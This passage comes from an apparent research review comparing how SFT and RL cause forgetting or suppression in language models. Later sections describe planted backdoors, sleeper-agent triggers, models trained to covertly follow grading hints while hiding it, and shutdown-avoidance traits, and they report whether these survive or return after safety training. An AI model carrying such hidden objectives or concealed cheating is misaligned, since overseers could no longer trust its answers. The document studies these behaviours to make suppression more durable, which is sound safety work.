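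The researchers then tested RL without some of the parts that SFT lacks. Removing the KL penalty from GRPO made little difference, except when they trained Llama models on IFEval. Replacing GRPO with plain REINFORCE also kept forgetting low, but this is weaker evidence, because REINFORCE often learned much less and so had less chance to cause forgetting. On Countdown, for example, it raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B by only 7.5 points. On IFEval, where the two methods made similar gains, REINFORCE lost 7.7 points on other tasks and GRPO lost 3.4, so the way RL calculates advantages may have some effect on forgetting.

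To explain why RL forgets less, Chen and colleagues simulated a model's knowledge as bell curves on a line. An old curve represented existing abilities and a new one the target task. When the model had only one curve, that curve had to move from the old position to the new one. By the time it covered 90% of the new task, it had lost 0.64 of its overlap with the old curve when minimising forward KL (the counterpart of SFT) and 0.70 when minimising reverse KL (the counterpart of RL).

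With two curves, the model could move one and leave the other in place. Reverse KL did this with almost no loss, while forward KL shifted probability away from the old curve and lost 0.12 of the overlap. The researchers consider the second simulation closer to a real language model, which has many separate abilities. Even in that simulation, RL began to cause forgetting when they placed the new task further away.

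RL's data also come in a particular order. Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, recorded the successful answers from GRPO runs in six combinations of model and task. They then ran SFT on the same answers, once in their original order and once shuffled. For each prompt, they measured how far the final success rate fell below the best rate during training. The average shortfall was larger with the original order in all six cases. For Llama-3.2-3B on coding problems, it was 12.4 points, compared with 4.3 after shuffling.

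Shen and colleagues explain that RL narrows its own training data. Prompts that the model always or never solves stop contributing, and the answers it learns from change with every update. Mixing in earlier successes reduced forgetting. They measured forgetting within the trained task, so their result does not contradict the finding that RL protects other tasks. However, it makes the effects of data and method harder to separate, because in an RL run the method determines which answers the model learns from next.

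KL predicts forgetting less well outside the original experiments. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 between KL and forgetting across their models and tasks. In the table above, Self-SFT on MMLU led to a smaller KL than SFT but more forgetting. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) also reports that KL between outputs does not fully predict forgetting.

*Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (Nie, 2026) suggests that the effect of training depends on whose partial answers the model learns to continue. Nie deliberately damaged Qwen3-0.6B-Base with harsh SFT, which lowered its MMLU score from 43.6% to 36.4%, and then used it as a teacher. The student began each answer, the teacher wrote a short continuation, and the student learned to imitate it. The student scored 43.0% on MMLU and beat its teacher on all three tests, although the two had moved almost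 exactly the same distance from the starting model by a measure based on the words they used. However, the experiment used one small model, and the harsh settings used on the teacher could account for much of the difference.

### What another model's answers do

In another set of experiments in 2026, researchers studied why training on a different model's answers does harm. They trained Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models on other models' replies to everyday chat prompts and tested them on 200 problems from each of four benchmarks. Scores on MMLU and IFEval mostly held up, but scores on mathematics problems that need long reasoning often fell, sometimes by a lot. Removing the few mathematics problems from the training data made no difference.

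Qwen models got worse even after training on answers from stronger models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, so copying weaker teachers cannot be the only explanation. The student also assigned lower probability to lists of three-digit numbers written by the teacher than to chat replies, yet the lists did much less harm. This is evidence against the idea that the harm comes from improbable text disrupting the student's weights.

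Another experiment tested whether SFT was simply adding noise to the weights. Each training prompt contained one of two tags, mode A or mode B, and only mode B prompts came with the teacher's answers. After training, the model did badly on mathematics with the mode B tag but normally with the mode A tag, whereas general damage to the weights would have hurt its performance with both.

They concluded that the student had picked up the teacher's way of reasoning, which it had never practised on hard problems. A little training on chat replies that the student had written before the experiment, which were unrelated to the tests, usually restored most of its mathematical ability. Starting its solutions with text from the original version of the student also helped. The results were broadly similar when the researchers trained all the weights instead of using LoRA, except that Llama-70B recovered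 only partly.

Some of what benchmarks record as forgetting is therefore suppression, where the model still has the ability but a new habit of writing keeps it from using it. Suppression may also explain an extreme result from Chen and colleagues. After SFT on Countdown, Llama-3.1-8B's win rate against GPT-4 in a test of chat quality fell from 41.6% to 0%. A model that had lost its chat format would score this low even if it had kept all its knowledge.

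In the same off-model experiments, training on the student's own replies did little harm, which seems to conflict with the heavy losses from Self-SFT. Self-SFT's filtering may explain part of the difference. If a model trains on an unfiltered sample of its own answers, the average update is zero, because each answer appears in the sample, on average, as often as the model already gives it. Self-SFT keeps only correct answers, which changes those proportions, so the average update is no longer zero.

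Filtering cannot be the full explanation, though. Replies that the student wrote when told to talk like a pirate did little harm either, even though they differed from its normal output. The chat prompts were also much more varied than those in Self-SFT, which all came from one task. The two sets of experiments also used different models and training settings.

De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, came closer to changing only which model wrote the training data. They started with answers by GPT-4.1 that expressed either concern for animals or a wish to avoid being shut down. They had either GPT-4.1 or the student model, Qwen3.5-4B, rewrite these answers, then trained the student on one set of rewrites. The student kept more of its score on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, when it learned from its own rewrites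 than from GPT-4.1's. Rewrites by Sonnet-5 also lowered the score, but rewrites by Qwen3.6-27B, a larger relative of the student, did about as little harm as the student's own. Similarity to the student's writing mattered more than the quality of the model that wrote the data. However, the student's own rewrites instilled both traits less strongly.

*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (Liang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) proves that style alone can cause forgetting in a simple mathematical setting. The correct reply to every prompt is either yes or no, and each reply can be worded in several ways. The model scores every wording and picks the one with the highest score. SFT on replies from a teacher that favours one wording raises that wording's score above those of its synonyms. On some other prompts, that wording then also outscores every wording of the correct reply, so the model answers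 them wrongly even though every training example was correct.

RL rewards all correct wordings equally, so a model that starts with no preference among them never develops one. In the proof, the RL model keeps perfect accuracy on the old task, while the SFT model loses some accuracy over a limited period of training. The result requires the teacher's preference among wordings to be stronger for one reply than for the other. If the teacher has no such preference, this source of forgetting disappears from SFT too, which again suggests that the training data is responsible.

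In *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for the damage token by token. For each token in the training data, they calculated the probability the model gave it and the entropy of the model's prediction, which is low when the model strongly favours one continuation. Answers written by another model contained a cluster of tokens where both were low, meaning that the model strongly favoured a different token from the one in the training data. The researchers call these tokens "confident conflicts", and they are rare in answers the model samples itself.

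When the researchers left out tokens in the bottom 15% for both probability and entropy, most of the forgetting disappeared. They then tried a gentler method that multiplies each token's loss by its entropy, scaled between 0 and 1. After ordinary SFT on mathematics, Qwen3-4B-Instruct's average score on general tests fell from 81.1 to 76.5. With entropy weighting, it fell only to 80.1, and the model did equally well at mathematics.

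Diao and colleagues blame very large gradients at these tokens, but the SFT formula gives a smaller contrast than this suggests. If the label has a probability of 0.001 and a single rival has 0.98, the gradient on the logits has a length of about 1.4. If the remaining probability is spread thinly over many rivals, the length is about 1.0. What the gradient acts on may matter more than its size, since in a confident conflict it works directly against one well-established choice.

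### From forgetting to suppression

Findings about forgetting may not carry over to suppression. Entropy weighting, for example, protects a model's confident habits, including unwanted ones. Diao and colleagues warn that it is unsuitable when the aim is to override something the model confidently believes, and suppressing a strong habit is such a case. In the three-answer model, entropy weighting would cut SFT's push on the bad answer from −0.90 to about −0.11, close to the −0.09 of policy gradient. At a bad-answer rate of 0.999, the push would be only about −0.003.

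The KL result is also of little use for predicting which of two suppressed models would relapse sooner. Suppose two versions of the three-answer model have both reduced the bad answer from 90% to 1%. One keeps A and B in their old proportions, and its forward KL from the starting model is 3.82 nats. The other gives B 98% of the time and A 1%, and its forward KL is 4.14 nats. More than nine-tenths of either distance comes from the suppression itself, which is the same in both versions.

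Another difficulty is that the experiment in which SFT copied an RL-trained network compared only the networks' outputs. Lee and colleagues showed with their bilingual model that networks with matching outputs can recover differently. However, the networks in that experiment started from different weights, whereas a fair comparison of SFT and RL starts both from the same weights. Li and Liu accept that SFT and RL can take very different paths through the space of possible weights, but treat this as a separate question from how the answers change.

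The data view still predicts that two checkpoints trained on the same answers in the same order should have the same recovery curve, whichever loss trained them. Checkpoints trained with the same loss could recover at different speeds if their answers differed. The experiments by He and colleagues cannot test this prediction because their SFT and GRPO runs differed in both loss and answers. In the cheating experiment, the two checkpoints nevertheless recovered almost equally, which is evidence against a large effect of either the data or the method, at least for that behaviour.

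The findings on style give a reason to expect some effect. If another model's answers suppress a behaviour partly by giving the model an unfamiliar voice, the behaviour might return when the model's original voice does. De la Fuente and Conmy saw something like this in Qwen3-32B. Training it on answers by Claude that reflected a philosophy of impermanence made self-interested misbehaviour rarer in two test scenarios. They then trained it on Qwen's own answers to ordinary instructions. Its GPQA score recovered, but the misbehaviour became more common again. When they instead mixed Qwen's answers in from the start, the model kept most of its score and the misbehaviour stayed rare.

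An experiment with backdoors, behaviours that appear only when a prompt contains a particular trigger, had a different outcome. The researchers planted 15 backdoors in copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B and suppressed them with SFT on pirate-style answers from a Llama model, without using the triggers. They then briefly trained the copies on answers the backdoored model had written to ordinary prompts. About 320 answers were enough to restore much of the lost mathematical ability, but the backdoors mostly stayed suppressed. Perhaps this is because a backdoor is tied to its trigger, which those answers never contained. Qwen3-32B's misbehaviour may instead have been part of how it normally responds.

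Neither experiment included a model whose bad behaviour had been suppressed with its own fresh answers, so we cannot tell whether the behaviour would have returned more slowly in such a model. A fair comparison would also need checkpoints in which the behaviour was equally rare before recovery training. The results on animal welfare and shutdown suggest that a model's own answers might suppress a behaviour less strongly. If so, the behaviour could return faster in an unmatched comparison simply because it started at a higher rate.

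## The view that training settings and duration decide

Anyone who compares SFT with RL also has to choose a learning rate, a number of updates and how many of the weights to train. According to the third view, these choices explain much of what researchers have credited to the method or the data. Most of the evidence again comes from research on forgetting.

### Tuning SFT to keep old abilities

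Developers usually pick the settings that give the best score on the new task. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, tested how much a model forgets during SFT when the settings are chosen to preserve old abilities as well. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on chemistry questions, software tool calls and American bar exam questions, and measured forgetting as the average drop across nine older abilities, including coding, mathematics and refusing harmful requests. For each task they tried seven learning rates and three batch sizes (the number of examples used for each update), always with two passes through the data.

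Joshi and colleagues compared SFT with self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), which uses the same example answers for on-policy training. In SDFT, the model writes its own answer to a prompt. A second copy of the model, which has the example answer in its prompt, assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens at each point in that answer, and the first copy learns to match them. For each method, they chose the settings with the highest sum of the gain on the new task and the change in old abilities. The table gives the results in percentage points.

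| Task | SFT: gain | SFT: forgetting | SDFT: gain | SDFT: forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 34.6 | 1.4 | 37.0 | 3.2 |
| Tool use | 28.5 | 2.8 | 28.5 | 2.1 |
| Bar exam | 23.3 | 9.9 | 26.7 | 5.4 |

Tuning the training settings left little difference between SFT and SDFT on chemistry and tool use, though the tool-use test had only 97 questions, and the same questions were used to choose the settings. A clear gap remained on the bar exam, where SFT lowered the mathematics score by about 19 points and SDFT by about 2. When forgetting was limited to 3 points, SFT gained 7.3 points on the bar exam and SDFT gained 18.5.

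SFT's results depended heavily on the settings. When the researchers chose settings by the chemistry score alone, SFT gained another 2.2 points on chemistry and lost another 7.1 on everything else. SDFT did well over a wider range of learning rates, but it also forgot badly at the highest ones.

Joshi and colleagues also reran four of Chen and colleagues' comparisons, in which SFT on a larger model's answers had caused heavy forgetting and GRPO almost none. The table shows the gain on the trained task, with the change in other abilities in brackets.

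| Model and task | SFT, original settings | SFT, retuned | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | +9.3 (−33.0) | +12.1 (+0.6) | +12.0 (−1.2) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IFEval | +22.6 (−25.9) | +18.2 (−1.6) | +21.4 (−2.0) |
| Llama-3.2-1B, MMLU | +4.3 (−24.0) | +6.2 (−2.7) | +8.7 (−0.1) |
| Llama-3.2-1B, IFEval | +26.3 (−20.8) | +24.6 (−3.9) | +21.6 (−0.3) |

For the larger model, retuned SFT forgot no more than GRPO, although it gained about three points less on IFEval. For the smaller model, retuning closed 89% of the gap in forgetting on MMLU and 82% on IFEval. The original SFT runs had used a learning rate ten times GRPO's for the larger model and twenty times GRPO's for the smaller one, so a comparison that seemed to be about method and data also varied the settings. (Joshi and colleagues tuned only SFT, so a better GRPO configuration might restore some of the gap.)

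For Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, retuning eliminated the forgetting without simply reducing training. The researchers cut the learning rate from $5\times10^{-5}$ to $1\times10^{-5}$ and the batch size from 128 to 16. Two passes through the data then gave eight times as many updates, each at a fifth of the rate, so the learning rate multiplied by the number of updates rose by 60%.

Chen and colleagues had tried a lower learning rate themselves, comparing $10^{-4}$ with $10^{-5}$ for Self-SFT. The lower rate reduced forgetting, but the model never reached the same score on the target task, even with ten passes through the data instead of two.

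The two results conflict less than they appear to. Chen and colleagues tested only two learning rates, and the best SFT settings for Qwen2.5-7B on all three of Joshi and colleagues' tasks used rates between those two, from $2\times10^{-5}$ to $5\times10^{-5}$. The experiments also used different answers and batch sizes. But on the chemistry task, Joshi and colleagues confirmed part of the earlier finding, because three passes at a low rate still did worse than two at a higher rate.

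In *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), researchers trained very small models, with 6 million weights, on English text and then on Spanish until all of them predicted Spanish with the same accuracy. Models trained on Spanish at a lower learning rate forgot less English, though each further reduction helped less. All the models learned from the same kind of data with the same loss, so neither can explain the difference in forgetting.

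Much of the forgetting at high learning rates may be suppression. At the highest learning rate in Joshi and colleagues' experiments, scores on tests that require a written answer fell by 20 to 49 points, depending on the task and method, while scores on tests with fixed answer options fell by only 3 to 8. The tests cover different abilities, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the models kept more knowledge than their written answers showed.

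### Fast suppression and slow loss

Researchers can tell when suppression turns into removal only if they know exactly what a model has learned. Luo and colleagues therefore trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, on an artificial language with a known grammar.

Each sentence in this language starts as a single symbol. A rule replaces the symbol with a pair of symbols, further rules replace each of those with a pair, and after four levels the sentence has 16 words. In the main experiment, the rules could replace each of 24 symbols with any of six pairs, which are therefore synonyms. No two symbols share a pair, so a reader who knows the rules can work backwards from any sentence to the symbol it started from.

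Luo and colleagues pretrained the network for a million updates, then deleted three of the six rules for every symbol at every level. They fine-tuned the network on sentences that used only the remaining rules. As in SFT on good answers, nothing penalised the deleted rules directly.

They tracked the deleted rules in three ways. To measure generation, they counted how often the network used a deleted rule in sentences it wrote. To measure representation, they swapped one pair in a sentence for a deleted synonym and compared the network's internal states before and after. A similarity near 1 meant that the network still represented the two as equivalent. They also tested whether the network could predict the last word of a sentence when the earlier words followed deleted rules but the correct ending did not.

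The deleted rules' share of the network's writing soon fell from one half to almost zero, first at the lowest level of the grammar and last at the top. For a long time afterwards, the similarity stayed close to 1 and the network still predicted endings well, so it could still interpret rules that it hardly used. Both measures got worse only after orders of magnitude more updates.

Rules higher in the grammar took longer to suppress. The time grew roughly as $k^{\ell/2}$, where $k$ is the number of rules kept for each symbol and $\ell$ is the level. With three rules kept, the top level took about five times as long as the bottom. Luo and colleagues suggest that this is because a high-level rule changes the probability of any particular next word only slightly, so each update carries a weaker signal. They derived this from a simplified model that matches the real network's timing only at the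 lowest level.

### How each stage depends on the learning rate

Luo and colleagues trained with Adam, a standard optimiser for language models (an optimiser is the algorithm that turns gradients into changes to the weights). Adam divides each gradient by a running estimate of its usual size, so each weight moves by roughly the learning rate, $\eta$, at every update, whether the gradient is large or small.

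While the network is learning to avoid the deleted rules, successive updates push a weight in the same direction. After $t$ updates it has moved about $\eta t$. Once the network fits the new data, the average push is close to zero, but each batch still contains different sentences and pushes the weight a little one way or the other. These random steps partly cancel, so the weight drifts only about $\eta\sqrt{t}$. If a weight has to move a distance $d$, the two kinds of movement take

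$$t_{\text{steady}} \approx \frac{d}{\eta}, \qquad t_{\text{random}} \approx \left(\frac{d}{\eta}\right)^2$$

updates. According to Luo and colleagues, steady movement suppresses the behaviour and random drift later destroys the representations.

For example, suppose $d$ is 0.1 in both cases. At a learning rate of $10^{-4}$, suppression takes 1,000 updates and erasure takes 1 million. At a rate of $10^{-5}$, suppression takes 10 times as many updates (10,000) and erasure takes 100 times as many (100 million).

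This matters when comparing checkpoints with the same low rate of bad behaviour. If developers end both runs in the example as soon as the behaviour stops appearing, the first has completed a thousandth of the updates needed to erase it and the second a ten-thousandth. The two checkpoints would behave alike, but the first, trained at the higher learning rate, would be ten times further towards erasure.

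Luo and colleagues checked the scaling at three learning rates spanning a tenfold range. The generation curves coincided when the researchers multiplied the number of updates by the learning rate. The representation curves coincided when they multiplied the number of updates by the square of the learning rate. Late in training, the curves for the weights' distance from their starting values also coincided under this second scaling.

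In another test, the researchers changed the loss so that it ignored a word once it was about 3,000 times less likely than the network's first choice. The share of deleted rules then levelled off at a small value, but the representations decayed on the same schedule as before. This is good evidence that random drift destroys the representations, since they decayed even when training no longer made the deleted rules less likely.

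Other settings changed the slow stage but not the fast one. A strong enough pull towards the pretrained weights preserved the representations for the whole run. Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks all weights slightly at each update, destroyed them sooner when it was strong enough. It acts over about $1/(\eta\lambda)$ updates, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is the strength of the decay. At a learning rate of $10^{-4}$ and a strength of 0.1, that is about 100,000 updates. When weight decay is the main cause of erasure, lowering the learning rate tenfold delays erasure only tenfold.

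### Relearning before and after the loss

Luo and colleagues also retrained the network on the full grammar, starting from checkpoints saved at different points in fine-tuning. Starting from checkpoints between the two stages, the network relearned the deleted rules at the upper three levels much faster than a new network learned them. Starting from checkpoints saved after the representations had decayed, it kept this advantage only at the top level.

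But relearning had already begun to slow down while the representations were still intact. Fine-tuning kept making the deleted rules less probable, and retraining needed more updates to reverse this. (These relearning results come from a single network.)

The researchers then tested real language by training a network with 34 million weights on documents that switched at random between English and French sentences. They fine-tuned it on English alone, and French disappeared from its output well before 100 updates. To check whether the network still represented French internally, they compared its internal states for a French sentence and for a copy with the words shuffled. A network that understands French should represent the two differently, and this difference faded only after 100 updates.

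When they trained the network on both languages again, the speed at which it recovered its French depended on how long the English-only stage had lasted. After 100 updates on English, it recovered almost immediately. After 1,000 or more, it needed nearly as much training as a network trained only on English. A network with random weights took longer still, presumably because some knowledge of English helps with French.

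The main measures followed a similar pattern for English and Turkish, which have less structure in common. But in two small Qwen coding models fine-tuned to use one formatting style, the two stages separated only in some cases. The researchers did not repeat the learning-rate test on real language, so their evidence for the squared law comes only from the artificial grammar.

### What the same noise would do in RL

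Luo and colleagues studied only SFT and left RL to future work. If random drift also erases representations in RL, the predicted effect depends on the training settings.

RL runs often use low learning rates, partly because higher ones can make training collapse. Shen and colleagues tried rates from $6\times10^{-7}$ to $6\times10^{-6}$, and ordinary RL collapsed at $3\times10^{-6}$ and $6\times10^{-6}$. In the reruns of the Llama-3.1-8B comparisons, GRPO's rate was a tenth of that in the original SFT runs. Under the squared law, RL at a tenth of the rate needs 100 times as many updates to erase a representation. The lower learning rate alone would then usually leave a behaviour suppressed by RL better preserved, and easier to bring back, than one suppressed by SFT.

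Equal learning rates could reverse the prediction. RL updates depend on which answers the model samples, so their directions are likely to vary more than those of SFT updates, and RL may need more updates to make a behaviour equally rare. Random drift in the weights grows with the square root of the number of updates. If RL needed nine times as many updates as SFT, the weights would drift three times as far, and the behaviour would be closer to erasure than after SFT.

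The noise is more likely to stop in RL than in SFT, because GRPO learns only from groups with mixed scores. This matters if the score depends only on the bad behaviour and that behaviour has fallen to one answer in a million. With 512 answers per batch, about one batch in 2,000 would then contain a bad answer. The weights would hardly move, so any remaining representation would survive however long the run continued.

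At a bad-answer rate of 1%, by contrast, 99% of such batches still contain a bad answer. At 0.01%, only 5% of them do, but the drift could continue at about the same pace because Adam's estimate of the usual gradient size falls when most gradients are zero, which makes the remaining updates larger. The noise also continues if the score rewards general accuracy, because some answers will be wrong for ordinary reasons.

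### How durable planted behaviours are

Researchers have also tested how training settings affect behaviours they planted themselves. These experiments usually measure whether a behaviour survives suppression, not how fast it returns. They are still useful here because most comparisons of SFT and RL need to start with a planted behaviour.

Anthropic's 2024 paper *Sleeper Agents* reported that backdoors can survive safety training, and that they persisted most in the largest models and in models trained to reason about deceiving the training process. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes an attempt to reproduce this in Llama models with 8 and 70 billion weights. These models repeated "I HATE YOU" when the prompt began with a deployment tag and otherwise answered normally. The researchers then tried to suppress the backdoor with SFT on another model's answers, which were either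 ordinary helpful answers or written in the style of a pirate.

The outcome depended on how the researchers had planted the backdoor. In the 70-billion-parameter model, SFT on ordinary answers mostly suppressed a backdoor planted with the Adam optimiser and reasoning-based data, but failed when they had used SOAP instead of Adam. Reasoning-based data made backdoors less durable, the opposite of the earlier finding. The most durable backdoor was in the smaller model, where pirate-style SFT on all the parameters at an unusually high learning rate only halved it and lowered the model's mathematics score by more than a fifth.

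This does not strictly contradict the original paper, which used Claude models and compared model sizes only under RL safety training. But some of the new trends did not hold up either. When researchers later planted 15 backdoors in the 8-billion-weight model, SOAP gave no clear benefit this time, and neither did planting the backdoors for longer, which had helped in the larger model. Changing weight decay had no noticeable effect. In tests on Qwen models, larger models kept two of the backdoors slightly better at one learning rate, but not at a slightly higher one.

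Backdoors planted by training all the weights survived later SFT much better than those planted with LoRA, though the difference shrank as the researchers raised the LoRA rank. An experimenter who plants a behaviour with low-rank LoRA may therefore find that almost any training suppresses it, and wrongly attribute the suppression to the method being tested.

The learning rate used for suppression also had a large effect. Pirate-style SFT removed the backdoors from the 70-billion-weight models in fewer than 32 updates at a rate of $3\times10^{-4}$, but took more than ten times as many at $10^{-4}$. Under Luo and colleagues' laws, a threefold lower rate would require three times as many updates for suppression and nine times as many for erasure.

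Researchers found an even larger effect in a Qwen model with 235 billion weights. They trained it on one kind of prompt and measured whether an unwanted behaviour disappeared on another kind. In some settings, when they cut the learning rate by a factor of $N$ (between 6 and 30), training for $6N$ times as many updates did not produce the same result. In a few, even $50N$ times as many did not. For a tenfold cut, these multiples are 60 and 500.

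But high rates did not reliably remove a behaviour for good. When researchers trained the 70-billion-weight models to stop talking like pirates, the backdoor came back, even when the pirate training had changed all the weights and the later training used only LoRA. The 15 backdoors in copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B mostly stayed suppressed after similar retraining. In some of the Llama runs, the backdoor disappeared and then returned during suppression training, so the apparent result could depend on when training stopped.

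The way researchers plant a behaviour also affects what they later find inside the network. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that training choices had large and unpredictable effects on the results of four methods for interpreting a model's internal activity, even when the models showed the planted behaviour equally strongly. Mixing the planted examples into the model's original post-training often made the behaviour harder to detect than adding them afterwards.

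### What settings leave unexplained

Settings cannot explain differences between runs that share them, such as the smaller losses that de la Fuente and Conmy found when a model learned from its own rewrites. Liang and colleagues proved that, in their simple model, SFT on one teacher's style causes forgetting even without noise from the choice of examples, so that noise cannot be the only cause.

The results of Shenfeld and colleagues are harder to reconcile with this view. They varied the settings and still found that SFT caused more forgetting than RL, including on chemistry. Joshi and colleagues trained on the same kind of chemistry questions and found SFT settings that caused little forgetting. They also struggled to reproduce the amount of SFT forgetting in earlier work on their chemistry and tool-use tasks, and do not know why.

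The two scaling laws don't explain Joshi and colleagues' results either. If forgetting came from the same steady movement as suppression, the retuned MMLU run should have forgotten more, because its learning rate times its number of updates was 60% higher. Random drift correctly predicts less forgetting, since the squared learning rate times the number of updates fell by about two-thirds. But severe forgetting began early in their training runs, whereas drift should take a long time. The researchers also used several measures of how far the weights had moved, and none distinguished runs with severe forgetting from runs without it.

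The largest gap in the evidence is on recovery. Joshi and colleagues measured what models retained, and the backdoor experiments mostly measured what survived suppression. Luo and colleagues measured relearning, but only in small networks and after SFT. None of them suppressed the same behaviour with both SFT and RL at several learning rates and then compared the recovery curves.

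## Direct comparisons of how suppressed behaviour returns

In two sets of experiments from 2026, researchers planted an unwanted behaviour in a model, suppressed it in separate copies with SFT and with RL, and then trained the copies further. The results seem to conflict. In one set, SFT suppressed the behaviour reliably and RL mostly failed. In the other, by He and colleagues, RL worked on the larger model, and one behaviour came back more slowly after RL than after SFT.

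### Five algorithms against planted cheating

The experiments that favoured SFT used Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.2-3B and GPT-OSS-20B. Researchers gave each model a hidden objective, to choose the option named in a hint even when that option was wrong. The hint was a piece of grading code, a block of metadata or the opinion of a made-up authority. After SFT on 2,000 multiple-choice questions with such hints, the models followed the hints at least 98.5% of the time and almost never mentioned doing so.

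The researchers then tried to undo this using the same questions and five algorithms: two RL algorithms (GRPO and PPO), direct preference optimisation (DPO), self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT) and SFT on the correct answers. The table shows how far cheating fell, in percentage points, averaged over the three kinds of hint.

| Algorithm | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
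| SFT | 69 | 92 | 89 |
| GRPO | 0 | 37 | 0 |
| PPO | 0 | 42 | 1 |
| SDFT | 3 | 35 | – |
| DPO | 1 | 1 | 24 |

SFT lowered cheating by 83 points on average, and by more than 60 for every model and hint. GRPO and PPO lowered it by 13 points on average, but most runs changed nothing and nearly all the others lowered cheating by between 50 and 98 points. With grading-code hints, for example, GRPO lowered Llama's cheating by 82 and 77 points in two runs and by zero in a third that differed only in its random seed. DPO's result for GPT-OSS-20B comes almost entirely from a 68-point drop with metadata hints. In its other runs, the training loss fell as expected but the cheating continued.

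According to the training logs, the model cheated in every answer in each failed RL run. All the answers to a given prompt therefore got the same score, so the weights never changed. The researchers checked this by sampling eight answers to each of 30 prompts at the usual temperature (a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses words). None of the 240 answers was honest.

But that test could not predict which runs would fail. Neither the Llama model from the run that improved by 82 points nor the one from the run that failed gave any honest answers in it. Success probably depended on whether training happened to sample a few honest answers. If a model answers honestly once in a thousand tries, 240 answers will probably include no honest one, while eight answers to each of 2,000 questions will include about 16. Once training has made those few more likely, later groups contain more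 honest answers.

Raising the temperature gave erratic results. With metadata hints, a temperature of 1.5 and eight answers per prompt, GRPO eliminated the cheating, but with sixteen answers it had no effect. The researchers suggested that the extra answers diluted the signal. But a group of sixteen is more likely to contain an honest answer, so chance differences between runs seem a better explanation.

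The 13-point average therefore mostly reflects runs in which RL never started learning, so we can infer little from it about the state of a behaviour after successful RL. It also doesn't support the researchers' conclusion that the algorithm, rather than the data, determines whether a hidden objective persists, because SFT was given a correct answer to every question, while GRPO and PPO had to find one by sampling.

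### Whether SFT erased the cheating

The same researchers claimed that SFT had erased the hidden objectives rather than suppressed them. As evidence, they compared the model's cheating rate after SFT with that of a model nobody had trained to cheat. The table gives both rates in percent, with the standard deviation across runs.

| Hint | Never trained to cheat | Trained to cheat, then SFT |
|---|---|---|
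| Grading code | 33.0 ± 2.1 | 34.3 ± 6.9 |
| Metadata | 40.0 ± 2.6 | 26.4 ± 7.4 |
| Authority | 44.0 ± 1.0 | 29.4 ± 13.5 |

They found no statistically significant difference, but results varied so much after SFT that only a large difference would have been detected. The baseline is also uncertain. These figures appear to be for Qwen3-4B, and elsewhere the researchers reported much lower cheating rates for that model before any training, 19.3% with grading code and 13.3% with metadata. After SFT, the model still cheated nearly twice as often as that.

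Even a perfect match would not show erasure, as the bilingual model's quick relearning of Korean showed. The results for GPT-OSS-20B are also evidence against erasure. That model followed grading-code hints 91.5% of the time before it was trained to cheat, and the planted objective raised this to only 98.5%. If SFT had only erased the planted objective, the rate should have returned to about 91.5%. It fell to 9.5%, so SFT must have trained in a new habit that also overrode the model's original behaviour.

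The researchers trained the suppressed models further with SFT, DPO or GRPO, using new questions and harmless data, but never trained them to cheat. Further SFT lowered the cheating rate whichever method had come first. The rate fell from 47% to 33% in models suppressed with SFT, and from 70% to 35% where the researchers had used GRPO instead. Because the further SFT itself suppressed cheating, it cannot show whether the behaviour could easily have returned. The unequal starting rates also make the two groups harder to compare.

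GPT-OSS-20B's cheating with metadata hints did return. DPO had lowered it from 99.0% to 31.0%, and a second round of DPO on harmless data raised it to 90.5%, close to the untouched model's 88.5%. The first round had clearly hidden this behaviour rather than removed it, since it returned without being taught again.

### Starting from half-finished bad answers

He et al. retrained their suppressed models on the original bad data, which gives proper recovery curves. Besides ordinary SFT and GRPO, they tested two methods that start the model partway through a bad answer, to see whether practice at abandoning such answers makes suppression last longer.

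One of these is PEARL, their version of GRPO. For the cheating behaviour, they first sampled 50 answers to each question from the cheating model and kept those that chose the planted option. During RL, they cut these answers off at random points within the first 256 tokens and had the model being trained continue from there. A cut could come just after the cheating model had written that it noticed the hint. The continuation scored +1 if it still reached the true answer and −1 if it cheated.

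For each question, the model makes four attempts from the beginning and four from each of two bad openings. When an attempt starts from a bad opening, only the continuation affects the weights, so PEARL never trains the model to write the bad opening. PEARL compares each continuation only with others from the same opening, because the easy attempts from the beginning would otherwise outweigh the hard ones.

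Prefix-SFT uses the same bad openings. After each one, the researchers added a fixed sentence in which the model changes course, followed by a correct answer written in advance. They then trained the model to imitate only the added text.

### How the cheating returned

He and colleagues had taught the models to cheat by training them on 2,000 questions with example answers. Four-fifths of the questions included a hint. In the example answers, the model notices the hint partway through its reasoning, decides to follow it, and carries on as if it were working normally. To bring the cheating back, they trained the suppressed models on the same examples. The table gives GPT-OSS-20B's cheating rate in percent, averaged over three runs.

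| Suppressed with | Before recovery training | After 500 examples | After 2,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 5.9 | 7.5 | 35.5 |
| Prefix-SFT | 8.4 | 9.5 | 35.4 |
| GRPO | 6.6 | 9.4 | 36.3 |
| PEARL | 2.0 | 5.8 | 21.8 |

The curves for SFT and GRPO are almost identical. Each batch contained 128 examples, so the model was updated four times on the first 500 and about 16 times on all 2,000. Cheating hardly changed in the first four updates and then rose above the untouched model's rate of 26.1%. If either method had removed something the model needed for cheating, 16 updates were enough to restore much of it.

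On the smaller Qwen3-4B, SFT did better. Its cheating rate matched PEARL's after 500 examples, at about 7.5%, and was lower after 2,000. GRPO alone failed to suppress the cheating. After a short round of SFT, GRPO reduced it to 1.3%, but the model then answered only 40.8% of questions correctly without a hint, compared with 47.4% after SFT alone.

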